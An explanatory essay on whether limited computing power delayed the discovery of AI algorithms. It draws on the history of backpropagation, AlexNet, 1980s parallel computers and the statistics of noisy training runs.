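# How Limits on Computing Power Shape the Discovery of AI Algorithms

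## What it means to say that compute drives the discovery of algorithms

An artificial intelligence (AI) system needs algorithms, data and enough computing power, or compute, to run the algorithms. The algorithms are methods, such as the design of the network that processes the input and the rule that adjusts the network during training. Researchers described artificial neurons, layered networks and the statistical prediction of text between the 1940s and the 1960s, but machines able to put those ideas to serious use arrived decades later. Scarce compute clearly delayed the practical use of these ideas. It is harder to tell whether it also delayed the ideas themselves, so that more compute would have produced today's algorithms sooner. People often answer that question with evidence that bears only on the delay in practical use.

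### Units and measures

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures how much computation a job takes, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a day at that speed comes to a little under 10^20 FLOP. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) separates the two quantities because discoveries depend on them in different ways. Testing a new way to split a model across thousands of chips may take few operations in total but still require thousands of chips.

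Training compute produces a finished model, while experimental compute goes into the research runs that test ideas, including the runs that fail. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12 and 23 percent at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest isn't all experiments (some of it generates artificial training data), and the figures count dollars, not FLOP. Still, judging the compute behind a discovery by the size of a released model leaves out most of what these companies spent on R&D compute.

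Algorithmic progress means changes in method that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured this progress by tracking how much compute it took to match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, it took one forty-fourth of the original compute.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the corresponding figure for a single method, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs 6 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a given error rate and a new method needs 2 × 10^20. The compute-equivalent gain is 6 divided by 2, or 3. A laboratory with 2 × 10^20 FLOP would therefore reach the same error rate by adopting the new method as by keeping the old one and tripling its compute.

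The gain need not stay at 3 when the compute budget changes, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function f(C). The new method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. For some methods f is roughly constant. A method whose gain changes with C, usually by growing, is a scale-dependent improvement. Their main example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which they compared with an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly easy performance target and 29 times the Transformer's compute to reach a harder one.

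None of these measures counts discoveries. The research institute Epoch AI points out that compute requirements have fallen partly because training data has improved, and that a single discovery can look like years of steady progress if the method's benefits increase with scale and budgets keep growing.

### The argument and its ancestors

In *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (May 2026), Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson of MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that compute drives the discovery of algorithms. They begin with how early the ideas came. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron, in 1957. Neither had hardware nearly powerful enough to make full use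 of his idea. Brown and Fogelson estimate that training a modern model on a 1946 computer would have cost about 70 million times the world's present annual economic output.

They go further and write that with more computing power and data, the remaining algorithmic insights "might have been discovered even sooner". They give five reasons: impressive results would have shown earlier which research directions were promising, plentiful compute would have encouraged algorithms that exploit it, new researchers would have entered the field, neural networks would have found practical uses earlier, and more investment would have followed.

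These five mechanisms are separate, and any of them could fail while the others hold. Only the better signal about promising directions turns compute directly into knowledge. Researcher entry (the movement of people into a field or topic from outside it), practical use and investment all depend on decisions about careers or budgets. They also feed back on one another, since investment buys the machines that produce the next results. The encouragement to exploit raw power steers research without necessarily speeding it up, because people who work on methods that need a lot of compute are not working on methods that need little.

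Brown and Fogelson quote Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that the limited speed of ordinary computers kept simulated neural networks small. This is good evidence about the size of the networks, but it doesn't show whether larger ones would have led anyone to new methods.

The more of AI's essential ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s, the less people seem to have needed compute to come up with them, which is in tension with the claim that compute drives discovery. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each connection in a network should change, came into general use in AI in the mid-1980s, but Brown and Fogelson note that several people had found early versions before then. People did not need fast machines to invent it, though the field may have needed such machines to recognize its value. The argument is much more plausible if "discovery" includes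 a field learning that an idea works, as well as someone first writing it down.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, made much of this case fifty years earlier in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than nervous systems and blamed this gap for disappointing progress. He drew a comparison with flight, where engineers refine aerodynamics best after some experience with bad aeroplanes, which need strong engines. With more computing power, he argued, "competing presently impractical schemes could be compared by experiment", and the results would suggest improvements. Without it, researchers spend their effort looking for solutions that need little computation and may not exist.

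In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, though he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's factor of a million. McCarthy also proposed a test. By Moravec's estimates, one of the laboratory's newer machines could fully process an image in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, so if brute force could solve vision, someone should be able to show it by running a program overnight. This is a strong reply to the claim that a solution already existed and lacked only speed, but a weaker reply to the claim that compute drives discovery, because the hundreds of failed attempts on the way to a working method would each have taken a night too.

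Two decades later, Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI machines tend to improve at the pace at which AI researchers get faster hardware. By his account, the field "marked time" from 1960 to 1990 because the typical AI program still ran at about one million instructions per second, even as computers in general became vastly more powerful. He attributed this to money being spent on cheaper machines for a growing number of groups.

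### Three claims that travel together

Moravec's 1998 version is mostly about how well machines perform, while the 1976 version is partly about how people find methods. Writers easily confuse the two, so it helps to separate three claims.

One claim is that compute makes models more capable. With the method fixed, a larger model trained on more data performs better. Hardly anyone disputes this for modern neural networks, but it is not a claim about new algorithms.

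Saying that compute drives the discovery of algorithms can also mean that more compute makes known methods more valuable. Scale-dependent improvements, by definition, help more as compute grows. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was larger at larger compute budgets.

The claim here is that compute leads to new methods being discovered sooner. It does not follow from either of the others, as the fast Fourier transform shows. This procedure splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Doing this directly takes on the order of n² operations for n measurements, while the fast method takes on the order of n log₂ n, which is fewer by a factor of roughly n / log₂ n. That factor is 4 for 16 measurements, about 340 for 4,096, and about 50,000 for a million. Transforming a million measurements by hand is impractical, so electronic computers made the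 method far more valuable. But they had no part in producing it, because Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked it out in 1805 while calculating the orbits of asteroids.

Gauss never published the method. Other people found versions of it over the next century and a half, but it spread only after James Cooley and John Tukey rediscovered it in 1965. By then, computers were available to run it, and it was urgently needed to detect Soviet nuclear tests from sensor data. So compute may well have sped up the method's recognition, even though it played no role in its invention. Backpropagation followed much the same pattern.

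The saving from a fast Fourier transform follows from arithmetic, and Gauss could have demonstrated it on paper. Most neural network designs have no such proof, so researchers have to train them to find out whether they help. If a method's advantage appears only at large scale, someone with small machines may try it, see little benefit and drop it, which would delay its discovery. Gundlach and colleagues argue from their own results that limits on compute hinder the discovery of scale-dependent methods as well as their use. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar classification but cautions that a method is not necessarily found at the scale where it pays off, and that researchers may often first identify scale-dependent methods in small experiments. The most important factual question in the dispute is probably whether small experiments are enough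 to identify the methods that pay off at large scale.

A shortage of compute might even help researchers discover some algorithms. According to another Epoch AI essay, it pushes laboratories towards risky ideas that would save a lot of compute, whereas a company with an enormous training run has more to lose from a failed experiment. Barnett likewise expects that tight limits would change which innovations people look for. Extra compute could therefore speed up the discovery of some algorithms and delay others.

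### Binding constraints, and a history that did not happen

Brown and Fogelson call hardware efficiency the binding constraint of the last 70 years. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage holds progress back, so adding more of the other inputs would help little. The economist Dani Rodrik and colleagues use the idea to diagnose why poor countries fail to grow. They argue that "not all constraints bind equally" and that reformers should look for the ones that matter most.

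Brown and Fogelson argue at length that hardware limited the capabilities of models. Even if they are right, the arrival of new ideas could have been limited by the supply of good researchers, or by luck, rather than by hardware.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whose computer sets the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, then dismissing most of the field and giving supercomputers to the rest should speed things up. Moravec answered with a toy model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a computer that costs the same. The price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI becomes possible once a researcher's machine reaches a fixed speed, which happens in year 20. Dismissing half the researchers and spending the savings on faster machines moves the date to year 19. Keeping only ten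 people moves it to year 14, provided those ten can make every necessary discovery by then. Moravec did not think they could, because ten people cannot do enough trial and error, and he conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

Hanson replied that the model still lacked a production function, a rule that gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of machines and people. An especially important property of this function is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra compute can make up for missing researchers if the elasticity is high, but if it is low, neither input is much use without the other, and the scarcer one limits the rate of successful trials.

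Even with the right production function, the claim that an algorithm "would have been discovered sooner" with more compute cannot be tested directly, because it describes a history that did not happen. Compute, money, data and the number of researchers all grew, which makes their effects hard to separate. Causation also runs the other way, since a promising algorithm gives people a reason to buy hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises the modern version of the question, which is whether algorithmic improvement would have been slower without the recent construction of data centres. Epoch AI warns that data on existing models is of little help with such alternatives, because it cannot show, for instance, what the techniques behind OpenAI's GPT-4 would have achieved with ten times the compute. The alternative history also needs specifying, because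 giving one laboratory a supercomputer in 1975 might have had quite different effects from giving every laboratory a slightly faster machine.

Some evidence comes from comparing fields that historically had large machines with fields that did not. Computer chess is the obvious case, since manufacturers lent chess programmers their best hardware while most AI researchers worked with much less. But Hanson pointed out that many researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they saw those problems as limited by computing speed, so the fields whose progress tracked hardware most closely may not represent the rest.

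A researcher today can train an old method and its successor at several scales and check whether someone with little compute would have picked the right one. This tests the idea that compute reveals promising directions, but it provides almost no evidence about careers or investment.

Published papers show how much compute their experiments used, but Barnett points out that this figure understates the researchers' total use because it leaves out failed and preliminary runs. It is also not necessarily the minimum required, since the researchers might have managed with less.

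Surveys can ask researchers how they would fare with more or less compute, but the answers are informed opinions about a situation most of them have not been in. Economic models can be used to estimate the size of the effect, but only by assuming its form. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, separates training compute from experimental compute and makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend only on experimental compute and a term that allows ideas to become harder to find as progress accumulates. The paper leaves out researchers' labour and defends the omission as both plausible and a simplification. This is reasonable for a forecast, but it means the model assumes that a slowdown in experimental compute slows discovery.

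## Neural networks before and after cheap graphics processors

Neural networks are the main historical case for the claim that compute drives discovery. They disappointed researchers for decades, then overtook other image recognition methods around 2012, a few years after cheap graphics processors became easy to program. If a shortage of compute held back discovery, the important methods should mostly date from after the machines improved. If people had already published those methods, or could have found them on older machines, compute explains when neural networks became useful but explains much less about when people worked out how to build them.

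### Early ideas and early machines

When Shannon published his work on predicting text in 1948, the US Army's ENIAC, completed in 1946, could perform about 500 FLOP per second, by MIT FutureTech's figures. A decade later, Rosenblatt had more computing power. He tested perceptrons on IBM computers and on the Mark I Perceptron, a room-sized machine with 400 light sensors. Even so, he wrote in 1960 that as a network gains connections, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive" (quoted in Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, 2020).

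Rosenblatt had ideas for several kinds of neural network even though computers were slow. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, a history that draws heavily on interviews with the researchers, reports that Rosenblatt's 1962 book covers connections that loop back to earlier layers, connections that skip layers, and networks that learn to associate pictures with sounds. He lacked a good way to train more than one layer, so he usually wired the first layer at random, kept it fixed and trained only the second.

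In 1988 IBM built Candide, a translation system that relied on word statistics from Canadian parliamentary records. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman became the first to combine Shannon's idea with Rosenblatt's when he proposed predicting text with a recurrent neural network. Such a network feeds its earlier state back in along with each new word, so it can take account of what came before.

The remark about slow serial computers (machines that do one operation after another) dates from the same year. It comes from *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990), and Brown and Fogelson quote only part of the sentence. In the rest of it, Widrow and Lehr add that even small networks had solved some surprisingly difficult problems. Researchers had plenty to try with fewer than 150 neurons, since networks that small could control simulated vehicles, generate speech and detect undersea mines.

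### Why backpropagation took so long

To improve a network, one needs to know how its error E would change with each of its weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections. The obvious way is to nudge one weight at a time and run the network again, which takes N + 1 runs for N weights. Backpropagation gets all N answers from one run forwards and one backwards. Suppose neuron j has output y_j and feeds neuron k through the weight w_jk. Neuron k adds up its inputs to get a total s_k and produces the output y_k = f(s_k). By the chain rule of calculus,

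∂E/∂w_jk = y_j · f′(s_k) · ∂E/∂y_k

∂E/∂y_j = Σ_k w_jk · f′(s_k) · ∂E/∂y_k

The lower formula gives each layer's values from those of the next layer, so the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. The procedure takes about as much computation as three forward runs, however many weights there are. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a digit reader with 9,760 weights. Nudging each weight in a network of that size would take over 3,000 times as much computation as working backwards.

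As with the fast Fourier transform, this saving follows from the mathematics and needs no experiment. But the formulas are useful only where f has a nonzero slope. Early researchers mostly used neurons that switch abruptly between off and on, for which f′ is zero almost everywhere.

Researchers discovered backpropagation several times before it became widely known. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces its essence to control theory, where it was understood by the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient version in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, without reference to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed the method at Harvard in about 1971 and published it in his 1974 thesis, but according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), it was not applied efficiently to neural networks until 1981. David Parker and David Rumelhart each rediscovered it in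 1982, and LeCun published related work in 1985. It became famous with a 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. A magazine column of the period, *Programming Paradigms*, undercounted the discoveries, listing three "before the discovery stuck".

Widrow's group at Stanford had a machine and a problem to work on, but turned to signal processing after failing to find a rule for training neural networks with several layers. Widrow said later that they would have "given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop". Their case doesn't fit the explanation by Thompson and colleagues that researchers abandoned much of the early work on neural networks because they lacked computing power. Hardware may still have played a small part, since Widrow and Lehr note that an abrupt switch is easier for a digital computer to calculate than a smooth curve.

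Liu lists six possible reasons why the first generation of researchers missed backpropagation. Bad luck is first, the belief that real neurons only fire or stay silent is second, and limited compute is fourth. Researchers distrusted methods that improve a network in small steps, because these can get stuck at a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves even though much better ones may exist elsewhere. Liu thinks cheap compute and data would have shown them that the local minima were almost as good as the best settings. Marvin Minsky, a prominent critic of neural networks, said in a 1991 interview that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation, and that he also expected it to get stuck.

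A shortage of compute helped in Werbos's case. His thesis involved fitting a statistical model to political data, and he programmed backpropagation because the standard method ran too slowly.

Simulation mattered in the 1980s. Hinton at first preferred Boltzmann machines, networks of randomly firing neurons with an elegant learning rule, and he told Rumelhart that backpropagation would get stuck. Terrence Sejnowski tried both on a computer and found backpropagation about ten times faster. After more than a year of trouble with Boltzmann machines, Hinton spent a weekend programming backpropagation himself and changed his mind. His test network had eight inputs, three neurons in the middle and eight outputs.

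That is at most 59 adjustable numbers. The experiments that changed minds were tiny. Even 10,000 passes through the eight patterns would take under 30 million operations, or minutes at a million instructions per second, the speed of Moravec's typical AI program.

Easy access to a computer may have mattered more than speed. Werbos took computer courses at Harvard partly because they came with computer hours, which were scarce. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher, argues in Serious Science that by the 1980s a dollar bought 10,000 times as much speed as it had when the method was new, which made the first experiments possible on desktop computers.

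### What graphics processors changed

Handwritten digits had been the showcase for backpropagation, but support vector machines, which sort examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between categories, then did better on them. Hinton recalled in a 2018 interview, excerpted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), that the machine learning community "really lost interest in backpropagation" as a result.

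Some speech researchers kept working on neural networks. In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) trained networks of increasing size to recognize broadcast news. Performance improved as long as they enlarged the network and the training data together, although doubling both brought smaller gains for the largest systems. This was an early version of the modern lesson about scale. The networks had a single hidden layer, and Ellis and Morgan were surprised that something so simple worked so well.

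In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) returned to digit recognition with a graphics processor. They wanted to know whether plain networks with many layers really failed, as most people thought, or just needed longer training. On ordinary processors, each training run could take weeks or months. Linking several computers didn't help much, because sending messages between them took too long. Special instructions that handle several numbers at once could speed up training at most fourfold, and the 60,000 training images didn't fit in a processor's fast memory.

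A graphics processor gets around these problems because training a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions that don't depend on one another. The chip does many of them at once and moves data to and from memory much faster than an ordinary processor. Video games had already created a mass market for such chips, but until 2007 programmers had to express any other calculation as graphical operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, a general programming language for its chips that resembles the widely used language C.

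Cireşan and colleagues ran backpropagation 40 times faster on one graphics card than on an ordinary processor. Their smallest network, with 1.34 million weights, misclassified 0.49 percent of the test digits. A network with 12.11 million weights misclassified 0.35 percent after 114.5 hours of training, which beat the best published result of 0.39 percent from a more complicated method. That training would have taken around six months without the graphics card.

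This is the best example in the history of the first mechanism that Brown and Fogelson propose, in which strong results show which direction is promising. Cireşan and colleagues learned something important about a known method without needing a new one. They used backpropagation, which they called "the ancient algorithm", and distorted the training images with a method published in 2003.

More computing power even made one algorithm, a workaround for small machines, unnecessary. Before 2010, researchers often trained deep networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data first, because training all the layers together from random starting weights did not seem to work. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets* did without this step, and so did leading speech systems a few years later. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) describes those systems as quite similar to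 much older ones, but with more computing power, more data and better techniques for adjusting the weights.

### What was new in AlexNet

AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, combined old parts with new ones. It used backpropagation for training and the convolutional design from LeCun's digit reader, in which the network applies the same small detector across the whole image. Others had already trained such networks on graphics processors by 2005.

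The most obvious change was the size of the network and its training data. AlexNet had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's network. It trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, while LeCun's network trained on 7,291 digits. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 18.9 percent of the test images, considerably fewer than earlier systems missed.

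Krizhevsky et al. (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, also report two changes of method. To speed up training, they used "non-saturating" neurons, which pass positive inputs through unchanged. The output of older neurons flattens out for large inputs, so its slope shrinks towards zero and the weights barely change. To reduce overfitting (learning the training examples too specifically), they used dropout, a method they described as new, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.

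Greater computing power may have led to the discovery of dropout. Overfitting is a serious problem when a network has 50 weights for every training image, so building large networks gave people a reason to look for a remedy. They may not have needed large networks to find it, which a researcher can test by going back to a small one.

### Rebuilding a digit reader from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader, a four-layer network of about 1,000 neurons that read images of 16 by 16 pixels. LeCun's group had trained the original for three days on a Sun workstation, going through the training set 23 times. Karpathy's laptop trained his version in 90 seconds. The original data no longer seem to exist, so he made a substitute from a later collection of digits. His version misread 4.09 percent of the 2,007 test images, compared with 5 percent in 1989.

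He then added modern methods one after another, keeping each as he went on.

| Version of the network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 design | 4.09% |
| Modern error measure, based on the probability given to the correct digit | 4.38% |
| AdamW, which sets the step size separately for each weight | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel, 60 passes | 2.19% |
| Dropout and non-saturating neurons, 80 passes | 1.59% |
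| All of the above, with about 50,000 training images | 1.25% |
| Rebuilt 1989 design, with about 50,000 training images and 100 passes | 2.74% |

With the original amount of data, the number of misread digits fell from 82 to 32. The smaller changes along the way, such as the one from 82 errors to 87, could easily be chance, but the overall improvement is far too large for that. Achieving it in 1989 would have lengthened training from three days to almost twelve, which a patient laboratory could have tolerated.

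Dropout, which appeared in 2012, helps on a network that ran on a 1989 workstation. Karpathy found that switching to non-saturating neurons alone made no substantial difference, so someone testing them on a small network might well have given up on them. Shifting the images by a pixel is so simple that the only obstacle was probably that nobody thought of it, or thought it worth twelve days of training.

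Karpathy ran only a handful of experiments, and he knew what to try because he had 33 years of hindsight. Someone in 1989 who had to test a hundred ideas, most of them bad, at three days each would have needed most of a year on one workstation. Hindsight is also a weakness of McCarthy's overnight test.

Karpathy also found that several later inventions did little for such a small network. He judged that much further improvement would have required a larger network and eventually a bigger computer. He did not train the larger network, so how much it would have helped is unknown.

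### The parallel computers of the 1980s

A few researchers in 1989 had access to a bigger computer. Michael Witbrock and Marco Zagha of Carnegie Mellon University wanted a neural network that could transcribe continuous speech, but even recognizing spoken digits took about a week per run on their Convex C-1, a small supercomputer. They then got to use IBM's GF11, an experimental machine with 566 processors. In *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, Witbrock and Zagha (1989) measured how many connections the GF11 could process per second, counting the forward and backward runs together, and collected figures for other machines.

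The last column below gives the estimated time each would have needed for 2 × 10^15 weight updates, about as many as Cireşan and colleagues used to train their best digit-recognition network.

| Machine | Million connections per second | Time for 2 × 10^15 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sun 3/75 workstation | 0.01 | about 6,000 years |
| Convex C-1 | 1.8 | 35 years |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 7 | 9 years |
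| Connection Machine CM-2 | 40 | 19 months |
| GF11 | 901 | 26 days |
| Graphics card, 2010 | up to 5,000 | 5 days |

Two decades before the graphics card, GF11 had about a fifth of its speed by this measure. But the comparison makes GF11 look better than it was. Each processor stored its own copy of the network and had room for at most about 170,000 weights, far short of 12 million. GF11 was also fast only when it changed the weights rarely. In the benchmark it changed them once per pass through the data, whereas a network that learned to pronounce English text needed just ten passes if the weights changed after every example. Witbrock and Zagha admitted that, on this task, their simulator might conceivably learn more slowly than one of the slower machines.

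GF11 was also hard to use. Only 356 processors were fully usable, the disks did not work, and hardware errors were so frequent that the program had to discard absurd weight changes. The processors couldn't divide, so the program had to look up values of the neurons' response curve in a table. The project reached an impressive speed but did not produce a speech recognizer.

In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues used a machine with up to 65,536 simple processors. They demonstrated their program by cleaning up noisy images of 64 characters. Their main lesson was that one often has to rethink an algorithm to run it well on such a computer. In *Automatic Target Recognition on the Connection Machine*, Buchanan combined neural networks with stereo vision to identify targets and called the approach promising.

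These projects are evidence against any simple version of the argument, because very fast machines ran neural networks and no burst of new methods followed. But they are a poor test of what plentiful experimental compute would have done, since the programmers put so much effort into getting one algorithm to run at all. The Convex C-1, which Carnegie Mellon used for ordinary research, may be a better comparison. In theory, it was about 40 times as fast as LeCun's workstation at this kind of work, which would have cut a three-day run to under two hours. A laboratory with such a machine could have tested many training tricks, including dropout.

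### Data and software

The strongest alternative to compute as an explanation for the delay is a lack of labelled data. In Karpathy's experiment, extra data cut the error of the 1989 design by a third with no change of method, and AlexNet would have been pointless without a dataset like ImageNet. Brown and Fogelson answer that large datasets also depend on hardware, because collecting them requires the internet and millions of people with cheap computers. This is convincing for text and photographs but less so for digits, because one person spending three seconds on each could label the additional 43,000 images in about 36 hours, if the images were already available.

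Using more data also takes more compute. In Karpathy's run on the larger dataset, the network trained on about 30 times as many examples as in 1989, which would have taken LeCun's workstation three months. With runs that long, a bigger dataset was of little use. Compute can also substitute for data. Cireşan and colleagues applied new distortions to their digit images before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

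The role of software is harder to assess. LeCun's group wrote its own neural network simulator, and Karpathy thinks its interface may have resembled the ones in use now. Werbos had added backpropagation to a statistics package at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, where anyone with access could have used it, but hardly anyone in AI noticed. So some good tools existed early but had little effect by themselves. But GF11 and graphics processors before CUDA were so hard to program that, in practice, only specialists could use their speed. Graphics processors were already faster than ordinary ones by the time of the first neural network experiments on them in 2005, but the speed-ups were modest, and the record on digits came three years after CUDA.

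### What the timing can settle

Backpropagation, convolutional networks and recurrent text prediction were all in print by 1990, so nobody needed a graphics processor to invent them. The AI researcher David Ha goes further in the preface to Schmidhuber's June 2026 retrospective on his group's work in Munich, dating "virtually every core building block" of modern systems to a few months of 1991. akmaier replies in *Five Months in Munich* that an honest account also has to credit the laboratories that turned those sketches into working systems. Even if Ha is right, his dates don't establish how many of those sketches anyone could have recognized as important at the time.

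Dates are much less useful for explaining the breakthrough itself. CUDA, ImageNet, the digit record and dropout all arrived between 2007 and 2012, so the timing fits almost any combination of causes. It is even harder to separate the causes of later progress, because spending on AI soared after 2012. The choice of which ideas to date is also biased. Neural networks suited graphics processors unusually well, an instance of what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, and methods that suited some other machine may have been just as good but left little record.

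The historical record also leaves out ideas that nobody had. Researchers would not have looked for the solution to a problem that slow computers kept them from running into, so historians would have no neglected paper from 1970 to find. Normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, may be an example. Karpathy counts it among the inventions that matter only in much larger networks, where it mostly helps keep training stable. Someone with a four-layer digit reader in 1989 would have had little reason to invent it.

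## How experiments with more compute show which ideas work

The first of Brown and Fogelson's five mechanisms is better feedback from experiments. A laboratory's compute limits how many new designs it can train and test, and at what size.

### More experiments, faster ones or larger ones

Running more experiments helps when people have many ideas and can't tell which are good. They can test each idea once, or repeat one test many times to average out chance. Running the same experiments faster helps when each one depends on the result of the last, as when someone is trying to find out why a network won't train. Running them faster requires more FLOP per second but no more FLOP in total. The speedup is limited because a run spread over too many chips spends most of its time passing data between them. Only larger experiments can reveal an effect that small models don't have.

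The compute needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) times the amount of data. People usually increase both together, so doubling the model's size quadruples the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million parameters, or 65,536 models with 4 million. A laboratory with enough compute for the large run has to decide whether it would learn more from that run or from many small ones.

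### A worked example of an advantage lost in noise

Two training runs with the same method rarely give the same result. Each starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in a random order, and a number called the seed sets both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of a language model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of about 0.008 from one seed to another. (The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.)

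Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method lowers the loss by 0.002 in small runs and by 0.04 in runs with 100 times as much compute, and that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.008 across repeated runs at both sizes. The difference between one old run and one new run then has a standard deviation of 0.008 × √2, or about 0.0113. If each comparison uses one run of each method, the new method has the lower loss in 57 percent of small comparisons and more than 99.9 percent of large ones.

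Repeating the small comparison would eventually give the right answer. To find a true difference δ when the standard deviation between runs is σ, a researcher needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

runs of each method. The 1.96 holds the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. In the small runs σ/δ is 4, so n is 15.7 × 16, or about 251, and the comparison takes 502 runs altogether. In the large runs σ/δ is 0.2 and the formula gives less than one, so a single run of each method is enough, provided someone already knows how big the noise is.

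Two large runs use as much compute as 200 small ones, so the large comparison also takes less compute here. But because n is inversely proportional to the square of δ, larger runs save compute only if the advantage, relative to the noise, grows faster than the square root of the compute per run. If the new method's advantage had reached only 0.01 in the large runs, the comparison would have needed about ten runs of each method, which would use as much compute as 2,000 small runs.

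*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) compared two versions of a reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error. Their average scores differed by about 1,600 points, with standard deviations of about 1,100 and 1,450. Five runs of each version were too few to establish the difference, but ten were enough, as the formula predicts. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a small pilot of perhaps ten runs to measure the noise. This isn't feasible with the largest models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats repeated large runs as too expensive and instead estimates the noise from the last few saved versions of a single run.

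The noise also persists at the model sizes university researchers can afford. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), got very different benchmark scores depending on the random seed.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion parameters to test 19 changes to the Transformer, and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the unmodified model had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, and seven of the 19 changes scored within two standard deviations of the unmodified model. One of the seven, a combination called QK-Norm + GeGLU, was 0.34 points ahead, a lead that could have been due to variation between runs. In models of 3 billion parameters, the same combination was 1.7 points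 ahead and ranked first.

This case is much milder than the invented one. If the true advantage was 0.34 points, the formula gives six runs of each method, which would have taken about eight days on one of the machines that Zhao and colleagues used. A single pair of the larger runs took the equivalent of about 12 days on one machine. Their results also suggest that small runs are a good way to find out whether a change helps, but not which change helps most. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters stayed ahead of the unmodified model, by wider margins than in the smaller runs, but their order changed a great deal. The margins may have widened partly by luck, since Zhao and colleagues compared all seven with one run of the unmodified model. HybridNorm, one of the two clearest winners at 1.2 billion parameters, broke down during training at 3 billion with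 every seed they tried.

Repeating a small experiment doesn't help when a method's effect reverses at larger scale. In a film recommendation system described in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026), adding information about each film's genre made the model worse with a little training data but better with the full dataset. Repeating the small experiment would only have made people more confident in the wrong answer. The paper's remedy is to run experiments at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend.

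### Forethought's argument about discoverability

In August 2026 the research organisation Forethought argued more generally that if a method has the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale, a larger experiment makes it no easier to notice, and extra compute helps only by allowing more experiments. If the gain grows with scale, larger experiments make the method stand out from even a well-tuned version of the old one. Researchers then need less "research taste", the ability to recognise a good idea from weak evidence. Forethought describes undiscovered methods as lying in a series of pools, which open one after another as training runs grow. People explore each pool more thoroughly as more of them have enough compute for runs of the necessary size.

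Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer. By 2026, even a clumsy version might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, so people would be unlikely to keep missing it. Forethought therefore doubts plans to keep enlarging training runs while holding back new algorithms.

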